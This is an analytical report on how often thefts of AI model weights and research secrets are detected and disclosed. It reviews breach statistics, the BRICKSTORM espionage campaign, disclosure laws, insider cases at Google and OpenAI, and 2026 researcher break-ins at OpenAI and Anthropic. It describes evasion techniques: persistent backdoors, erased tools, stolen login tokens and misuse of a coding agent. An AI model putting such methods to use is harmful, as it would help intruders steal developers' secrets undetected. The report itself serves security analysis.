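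The theft from NXP went undetected at first and then undisclosed for years. The company knew of it in early 2020, but the public learned of it only in late 2023, when NXP confirmed that it had lost intellectual property.

Three of the six victims therefore kept a breach, or the worst part of it, quiet for three to eight years after discovering it. Late revelations like these overrepresent companies that knew about the theft. When a company knows, dozens of employees may know too, and any of them can talk to a reporter, but employees can't leak a theft that nobody there has noticed. So these cases don't show that companies conceal more thefts than they fail to detect.

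The Snowden documents are valuable because they came from the thief's side. Of the three victims in these two cases, one noticed only part of the operation and the other two seem to have noticed nothing. But journalists chose these operations from a huge collection because they were startling, so they are no more representative than the rest of the evidence.

These delays also mean that a few years without a reported theft are limited evidence that none happened. NXP's breach became public about six years after it began, and Nortel's after twelve. If someone had stolen GPT-4's weights when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and the theft took as long to surface as NXP's breach, the public would learn of it in 2029.

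### What dwell times leave out

The best-known statistics on detection come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations from 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

Victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. Attackers announce themselves mostly because they want a ransom, which spies don't. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims found about 60% of the intrusions and outsiders about 40%. The intrusions that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine for those that victims found, according to a news article reposted on longform.social.

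These figures are mildly encouraging. Companies are catching more intrusions on their own than they did a year ago, and others warn many of the victims that miss one. But the figures don't show how many intrusions nobody finds, because Mandiant can only measure how long an intrusion lasted if someone discovered it.

Mandiant's median time to discovery covers only break-ins that were discovered, so it doesn't measure how many were missed. If 90 companies discover break-ins after a median of 122 days, the figure is the same whether spies broke into 100 companies or 1,000, though the detection rate is 90% in the first case and 9% in the second. The breakdown of whether victims or outsiders noticed first has the same limitation.

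Dwell times for any one year also leave out intrusions that have not yet been discovered. The 2025 figures, for example, omit an intrusion that began in 2024 but is not discovered until 2028. If an intruder copied what he wanted and left before anyone looked, the intrusion may never be counted. The figures cover only companies that hired Mandiant, and these companies may be more attentive than most.

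### BRICKSTORM

In an espionage campaign that Google described in September 2025, a skilled group extended its dwell time with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets intruders return to a network whenever they like. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the program's use to groups with suspected links to China. From March 2025, Mandiant responded to intrusions at law firms, software companies, outsourcing firms and technology companies in the United States. The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average.

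The intruders put the backdoor on network equipment and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on a larger one. Ordinary security software doesn't run on such equipment, and companies often have no complete list of it. From there the intruders probably captured real passwords, so their later logins looked like staff logins. In at least two cases they copied a virtual machine that held important credentials. They could read the copy's files without switching it on, so the security software installed on it never started.

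The attackers used those passwords to log in to internal code stores and download whole repositories as ZIP archives. They also read the email of developers and system administrators at some of the victim companies. In several cases they deleted the backdoor when they finished, and investigators found it only by searching old backups. At one company they installed a new copy after the investigation began, with a timer that kept it silent for months.

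Many companies keep their logs for 90 days. If a company discovers an intrusion after 393 days, it has lost the logs from roughly the first 300, including the record of how the intruders got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that the affected equipment has little storage of its own, so investigators often have little else to examine. A company can therefore discover an intrusion and never learn what the intruders took. Microsoft's missing signing key is an example, and Gemalto may be another. Such cases count as successes in detection statistics, even though the theft itself may stay unknown.

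NXP found its intruders because they had also attacked an airline. Such luck is less likely with the BRICKSTORM backdoor. The group using it had different internet addresses for each victim whose samples Mandiant recovered, so finding one victim gave little help in finding the next. But Google published a scanning tool, and several companies have found the backdoor by scanning their backups. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* (2025) reported that Google expected companies to go on finding traces for at least two more years. So the detection rate for these intrusions is still rising, and a count made in 2025 was too low.

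Algorithmic secrets are vulnerable to this kind of campaign. The campaign is weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, because weights are far larger than a ZIP archive of code.

### Breaches that companies withheld

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) treats nondisclosure as a financial decision. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider discovered it. In the other 86, outsiders found the attack and the company called it immaterial or didn't respond.

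Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack itself, and by 3.56% when outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld. This suggests that companies hide the worse attacks, though part of the larger fall could be punishment for the concealment, which Amir and colleagues tried to control for. Two other measures of damage provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies' own estimates of their losses were three times as high for withheld attacks, but there were only 32 estimates.

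The study also estimates when a company will speak up. In its model, investors who hear nothing still mark a share down a little, in case the company is hiding something. The markdown equals the probability that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. Management discloses an attack only if the loss from admitting it is smaller than that markdown. If losses below the threshold are spread evenly, the average disclosed loss of 0.72% is half the threshold, which is then 1.44%. The probability at the threshold is therefore:

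2 × 0.72% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

This 40% is the level of investor suspicion at which a company starts to benefit from disclosing an attack, not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors seldom have reason to think it 40% likely that a particular company has just lost something, so the model predicts that companies will usually stay silent about serious attacks if they can.

We can roughly estimate the disclosure rate from these counts if we assume how often withheld attacks become public. If all of them eventually do, there were 47 withheld attacks, and companies disclosed 143 of 190, or 75%. If only half do, there were 94 withheld attacks and the rate was 60%. If one in ten do, there were 470 and the rate was 23%. The study's data can't show which assumption is right because they don't include attacks that stayed secret.

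The sample also probably understates how often the theft of a model would go undetected or undisclosed, because about three quarters of the attacks exposed confidential data such as card numbers, passwords and medical records. Customers notice fraudulent charges, and hackers advertise stolen passwords, but outsiders have much less to notice when research is stolen. However, technology companies made up 22% of the disclosers and only 9% of the withholders. Amir and colleagues suggest that these companies may face more lawsuits, or may discover and fix breaches faster.

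Ransomware gives a more recent check on disclosure, because it's hard to overlook an attack that locks a company's files and demands money. In *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, Adams and Moore (2025) examined annual reports from 61 listed American companies that outsiders already knew had suffered a ransomware attack between 2018 and 2021. Only 75% of the companies mentioned ransomware anywhere in those reports, and some of those mentions described a risk rather than the attack.

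The security firm BlackFog found a far lower disclosure rate, about 11%. It counted 264 publicly disclosed ransomware attacks and 2,160 undisclosed ones in the first quarter of 2026 (CIO Dive, 2026). BlackFog got its information from sites where criminals list their victims, and criminals have reason to exaggerate. Many of the victims are also probably small or private companies with no duty to disclose attacks. Even so, the figure suggests how low the rate can be when the law doesn't require disclosure.

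News of a breach may not reach the people who would decide whether to disclose it. In a survey by the security firm VikingCloud, nearly half of security leaders said they had withheld reports of "material" incidents from their board or executives in the past year, according to SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports*. Many feared punishment from their superiors. Lawyers criticised the survey as narrow, and its results also deserve some suspicion because a security vendor ran it.

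### Who has to report a stolen model

Legal duties could raise the disclosure rate, and there is some evidence that clear ones change behaviour. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before announcing it if state law clearly required them to report it. But most breach laws exist to protect people whose personal data has leaked. A file of model weights isn't a customer record, so its theft would not usually trigger them. The rules most likely to apply to an AI developer are these:

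| Rule | Whom it binds | Must the victim report theft of weights that has done no further harm? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Listed companies | Only if it is material to investors | The public | Four business days after finding it material |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Apparently not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
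| EU AI Act's code of practice | Developers that signed its security chapter | Yes, as a serious security breach | EU AI Office | Five days |
| EU network security rules (NIS2) | Cloud, data-centre and some other digital services | Yes, if the weights are a trade secret | National cybersecurity authorities | First warning within 24 hours |

The American securities rule is the only one in the table that would reliably lead to public disclosure. It covers material events, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A listed developer such as Google or Meta would have to decide whether the theft of a model was material. It could argue that it was not, because the model still works, customers have not left and a better one is coming out soon. After losing chip designs, NXP said it had suffered no material damage.

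The boundary between material and immaterial incidents is vague in practice. Among companies in Adams and Moore's sample that quantified their ransomware losses, the median was $17.9 million where the company called the incident immaterial and $44.5 million where it did not, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Mandatory filings are also rare. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported incidents since April 2024, and only 15 had used the form for material incidents.

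Companies have a reason to judge a breach immaterial. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell on average after material-incident filings between 2023 and 2025. Critics of the disclosure rule also have a reasonable argument for delay. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* explains that a prompt announcement can reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it.

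The rule also allows a delay on national-security grounds. The attorney general can postpone an announcement for 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary cases for 60 more. Any further delay requires an exemption from the securities regulator. F5 delayed its 2025 announcement for this kind of reason. A foreign state's theft of frontier weights would be an obvious candidate for such a delay, so the public might not learn of it for four months, even if the victim discovered it at once and considered it material.

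A privately held developer doesn't have to file a public report of a breach. It may have promised to tell its investors or cloud provider, but telling them doesn't make the breach public. OpenAI, for example, did not announce a 2023 intrusion into its internal messages. The press revealed it the following year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to private developers and mentions the theft of weights. But theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service that studied a stolen model in secret would probably not injure anybody for some time, so the developer could lawfully say nothing. The state keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

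The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required theft of weights to be reported if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and theft by a hostile state could well have met that condition. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's, so although its reporting deadline is much shorter, a theft that has hurt nobody appears to fall outside the duty to report.

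European rules come closest to requiring companies to report a theft even when it causes no other harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harms such as death or damage to critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice also treats the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a first report within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

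NIS2, the EU's general law on network security, may matter just as much. In 2024 the European Commission issued detailed rules under NIS2 for cloud providers, data-centre operators, social networks and similar services. These rules treat an incident as significant if it can lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets, which could include algorithmic secrets as well as weights. But they might not apply to a company that only develops models, and whether they apply could also depend on where the affected business is located.

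Under both European duties, developers report confidentially to officials. A developer could comply fully without the public hearing anything, so a government may know about a theft that has not been publicly confirmed.

### A range for the two rates

If a capable state steals secrets from a large technology company, a defensible range for the chance that the company discovers the theft within about three years is 20% to 80%. If the company does discover it, the chance that the theft becomes public in the same period is perhaps 10% to 75%. Together, these ranges imply that between 2% and 60% of such thefts would become public in that time.

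The upper end of the disclosure range matches the 75% of listed companies that mentioned ransomware and the best case in Amir and colleagues' data. Both figures come from attacks that were harder to hide than espionage. The lower end is close to BlackFog's 11%. Operation Aurora also supports a low figure, because Google was the only victim that both confirmed the breach and publicly blamed China.

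The detection range is closer to a judgement. A rate above 80% is hard to reconcile with evidence that intruders go unnoticed for a year on average and then erase their tools, and that one chip maker learned of its loss through an airline. A rate below 20% would mean that victims and outsiders usually miss thefts, yet they have caught several skilled groups, some after years. The rate could still be below 20% for the most elaborate operations, which RAND puts in its top category, but nobody outside the agencies concerned has seen enough of them to say.

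Model weights probably belong in the upper part of both ranges. Their size makes theft harder to hide, at least where the company encrypts its links and monitors outgoing traffic. An investigation would involve many people, including outside specialists and officials, and reporters follow AI developers closely, so a detected theft would be more likely to become public. Algorithmic secrets belong lower in both ranges. They are small, and an employee who passes them on from memory leaves no trace in any log. A company may also never learn whether a rival stole an idea or developed it independently.

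Both ranges are wide because every available measurement starts from breaches that somebody found. More statistics of the same kind would describe those breaches better but wouldn't show how many others there are. Years of searching old backups, or another leak from an intelligence service, would do more to narrow the range for undetected thefts. The range for undisclosed thefts depends mostly on law and on who happens to talk.

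## Intrusions and insider cases at AI developers

The public record of thefts at AI developers is short. It contains an intrusion at OpenAI in 2023, a Google engineer's conviction, a pending case against an OpenAI engineer, and a report that outsiders were able to use a restricted Anthropic model. Only the Google case has gone to trial, and the judge threw out the part of the verdict that tied the theft to a foreign government.

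| Case | What the person took or reached | Status | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, early 2023 | Staff discussions of model design | OpenAI did not report it to law enforcement | OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | Proven at trial; Ding is appealing | A jury found one, and the judge overturned that finding |
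| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Allegedly, recordings of meetings | Charged with eavesdropping; he pleaded not guilty | Prosecutors allege contact with Saudi officials, but have not charged him with spying |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, April 2026 | Reportedly, use of the model | Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating | None reported |

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. The fullest account is a *New York Times* article, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the *Times* that the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, and did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. A November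 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, adds that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels available to the whole company.

OpenAI's reply suggests that the hacker did not see anything OpenAI had restricted to a few people. But it also means that employees were discussing GPT-4's design where every colleague could see it, so an intruder needed only one ordinary employee's access to read it.

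Executives told employees about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the intrusion a national security threat, because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of nothing that connected him to another country's government. They did not inform the FBI. The public found out in July 2024.

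Nothing in the public record contradicts the executives' view of who the hacker was. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, and because it didn't involve law enforcement, no official investigation checked its conclusion. In the Microsoft cases, investigators with far more material took months or years to work out what had happened, and Microsoft published at least one explanation that turned out to be wrong.

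The intrusion caused an argument inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the danger that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

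In 2024 it was still reasonable to think such thefts mattered little. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else obtained it. Anthropic has since tightened its security because of what its newer models can do, so executives could hardly treat a similar intrusion as lightly now.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

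Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The files described the hardware and software for training and running large models: the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds from graphics processors, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. None of this is a model, but it would help a company that had bought thousands of chips and did not know how to make them work together.

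When the US Department of Justice first charged Ding in March 2024, it alleged that he had stolen over 500 files. A revised indictment in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and at trial prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets.

Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he didn't have to break in. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), his lawyers argued that much of the material was open to many Google employees and contractors. The jury did not accept this as a defence to theft, but it may well be an accurate description of Google's security. If so, many other people could have done the same.

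The uploads also went to an account on Google's own cloud service, which probably looked less suspicious than uploads to an unknown server. And a year's worth of documents is small enough to stay under a cap on outgoing data.

Ding also hid his absences. Between October 2022 and March 2023 he worked in China for another company, Rongshu, while a colleague regularly scanned his badge at a Google building, according to the indictment described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern. Rongshu had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a second Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade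 it".

Google noticed only when Ding sent another batch of files from its network to a personal account while he was in China. Google asked him about the transfer, and within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Google then reviewed surveillance footage and discovered the badge trick.

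Google's monitoring eventually caught a transfer from an unusual place, as it should. But Ding had made his first upload about 19 months before he resigned, and he downloaded the whole collection to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving. After his arrest, Google said it had strict safeguards and considered the case an isolated incident.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

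On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He held that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the strongest evidence of a government connection dated from months after the period the judge considered. In late 2023, Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power.

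The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, twice the top of the recommended range. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network and that he is appealing.

Because of the acquittal, the case can't be counted as a proven state operation. But *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, from Law360, reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a disorganised thief could copy Google's documents for a year before anyone questioned him, an employee with training and help from an intelligence service could probably do at least as well. Google has had good reason to improve its controls since 2023 and may have done so.

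### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and the account that follows is the prosecution's unless another source is cited.

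The device was a $24 microcontroller with a microphone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI determined that its contents were encrypted and that someone had installed it around 28 September. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near it on several dates.

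The room had no camera in late September. OpenAI installed one, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar recorder and his identification in a bag he had left in another room, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

Prosecutors also cite questions that they say Alfozan asked AI tools. A chatbot account in his wife's name had received requests for help building a recorder that ran continuously, connected to Wi-Fi and encrypted its memory card. He had also asked an internal tool where executives met. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex and says he repeatedly asked for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications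 ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state. An insider once had to search calendars and chat channels for such information, or ask colleagues who might remember the question. An AI assistant with access to internal records makes that search much faster, though its logs may also reveal who searched.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Its statement did not cover research discussions or business plans, the information a recorder in that room would capture.

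In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations made throughout September. They said that in many of these, speakers discussed "what may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date and content, made AI transcripts of some and apparently uploaded at least some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. *Antena 3* reports that the recordings total over 160 hours and that at least one is of a meeting with a foreign government.

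OpenAI's staff found the device about two days after it was installed, in what *Antena 3* describes as a routine check, and investigators recovered no files from its memory card. But if the prosecutors are right, the recordings on Alfozan's computer mean that he had been eavesdropping for about three weeks, so the two-day figure overstates how well OpenAI did.

Prosecutors have alleged that Alfozan had contacts with the Saudi state, but not that he received instructions from it. According to an October filing, he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. When the royal wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan answered "100", meaning he fully agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested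 OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. A Saudi military official paid for the tickets that Alfozan's wife and child used to leave the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors wrote that he seemed to have "considerable support from a foreign government".

The same filing left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that the original complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed or taken part in the recording, or that anyone had passed information to that government.

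The week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for another government. At the hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on the defendant's computer. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond, remarking that there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

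Senior officials have gone further than the charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the arrest by promising to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats, and the FBI's director spoke of counterintelligence. The defence describes Alfozan as an overcurious tinkerer with no special ties to the Saudi government. It says he gave investigators access to his phone and had an American citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November.

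His contacts with Saudi officials may have an ordinary explanation. He was a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh and had spoken on a podcast about advising Saudi companies and eventually going home, so he would have met officials in any case. The recordings, if prosecutors describe them accurately, are harder to explain innocently. But even if he stole secrets, he could have done so for his own career, as Ding apparently did.

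### What OpenAI's staff reported

After the arrest, several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

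The five described two weaknesses at OpenAI. The company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where researchers test new models. Employees often altered the tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the altered versions for flaws.

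In response to several of these points, OpenAI said much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository did not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. It said it had also restricted access to sensitive research, which one of the five sources confirmed, and now reviewed its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

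Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach. One of them said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security. This suggests that, at least by that summer, OpenAI's management also thought its defences needed a lot of work.

Five staff members are unlikely to be wrong about whether most of the code sat in one place, because engineers know which code they can open. In its reply, OpenAI didn't deny that the shared repository existed, only that it held the most important secrets. Independent researchers who took over employees' accounts in July 2026 got into the same repository, which gives the staff's account some outside support.

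The claim that a foreign government could easily obtain secrets is, by contrast, a prediction about an attack, and the employees who made it may not have known what the security team monitored or how quickly it would respond. Reporters also hear mostly from people who are worried or have fallen out with their employer. Some of the practices the employees described had changed before Reuters published its account. Their testimony makes it more likely that a state could have copied OpenAI's research unnoticed in those years, but it doesn't show that one did.

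Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, offered an explanation for why such warnings have little effect. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. This was his personal view, but the measures RAND lists for its upper security levels would slow research, and every separate repository makes it a little harder for one team to build on another's work.

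### Outsiders with a restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a small group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted these companies to fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to it.

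Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. At that point, it had found no breach outside the supplier's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

Using a model without permission differs from stealing its weights because the model still runs on machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can cut off access once it finds out. A few weeks of access to a model that finds software flaws could still be valuable to a state. Each additional company or supplier that a developer allows to use a restricted model is another that could let in an unauthorised user.

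### People and research secrets

None of these cases is known to have involved model weights. That is only weak evidence that the weights were safe, because none of the people involved is known to have tried to take them. Ding copied information about the computers he worked on, and the recorder behind a television could not have copied weights, which can take up several terabytes. The sources for the 2023 intrusion said that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps its models, but they did not say whether he tried.

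The cases provide much more evidence about research secrets. In both insider cases, the engineer was an employee, so login checks did not stop him.

Background checks would probably not have helped much either, because they screen for problems that exist at the time of hiring, and an employee can get an offer from a foreign start-up or a prince at any time. Ding had worked in the United States for years before Google hired him, and he began copying files about three years after that. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley and spent five years at Meta.

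Developers can't solve the problem by refusing to employ foreigners. *The Star* notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that barring foreign talent would significantly slow American AI research. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, and an intelligence service that knows which employees attract suspicion can recruit others.

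States recruit insiders at technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics of the government. The US Department of Justice had alleged that he received a luxury watch and cash. Ali Alzabarah, a second Twitter employee accused of helping the Saudis, left the country before prosecutors charged him. The information in that case was email addresses and phone numbers, and an AI developer's technical secrets are worth far more.

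A company has more control over how many people can see a secret than over who might betray it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing on secrets in a given year. If 3,000 people can read the main research documents, the chance that at least one will is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^3,000, or about 45%. If only 100 people can read them, the chance falls to about 2%.

The real benefit would be smaller, because a state that knew who the 100 were would concentrate on them. But it would first have to identify them and then find one who was willing to help. When everyone at the company can read the documents, the state can recruit whoever is easiest to persuade.

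## Authorised and research break-ins at AI developers

In 2026, two small groups of security researchers got into the internal systems of OpenAI and Anthropic and then told the companies how they had done it. Such break-ins are the nearest thing to an experiment on the developers' defences, because the researchers can report how long each step took, what it cost and where they stopped. Investigators of a real theft have to work out what the intruder wanted and took, often from incomplete logs.

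A company can commission such an attack on itself, called a penetration test. The two break-ins of 2026 were arranged less formally. Both groups reported their findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes, and both companies later said some of the researchers' conduct fell outside the rules.

### From OpenAI's forum to its code

OpenAI runs a public discussion forum on software from an outside company, Discourse. On 23 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, began examining how the forum handled uploaded images. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), the researchers, writing as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, report finding a flaw in a free image-processing library that Discourse relied on. The library's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before, but the forum ran a version without the change. Two days later, the researchers used the flaw to take over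 the forum's server.

People can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the server held their login tokens. The researchers were surprised to find that these tokens also worked on ChatGPT, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees. Through one employee's account, the researchers could use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the company's shared code repository. As proof, they had Codex propose a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped. The break-in took less than 72 hours, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they spent under $3,000 on AI.

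Microsoft made a similar mistake before the 2023 email breach by letting its business email accept a consumer signing key. A hardware key does not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker takes the token after the employee has logged in.

The researchers sent OpenAI their first report between 1 and 3 a.m. on a Saturday, San Francisco time, and got into the employees' accounts several hours later. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report, which is quick, but a spy would not have sent a report. In its statement to the *Journal*, OpenAI thanked the researchers for contacting it and did not claim to have noticed them first.

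Plumb (2026) reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that Hacktron's researchers deliberately avoided reading OpenAI's source code and did not test how much further they could go. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive data about private repositories. The two accounts don't quite match, perhaps because a coding agent has to read something before it can propose a change.

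A spy would have kept reading the repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal* that it held the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its weights, but OpenAI says the critical details of its models are elsewhere. A spy might also have reached Slack and email through the employees' accounts, since people can connect these services to ChatGPT and Codex.

### Anthropic's business software

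The second group worked for Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up that former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, had founded months earlier. The group reported its findings to Anthropic in early October 2026, and the *Washington Post* made them public on 26 October.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and attacked business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that human researchers failed for a few days and AI agents then succeeded. Both accounts may be true, but in Anthropic's its own defences held and its suppliers' failed, while in TechRadar's the switch to AI agents may explain the success.

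The agents found ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in less than 12 hours. Cathedral told the software suppliers about the flaws, and nobody has published the suppliers' names.

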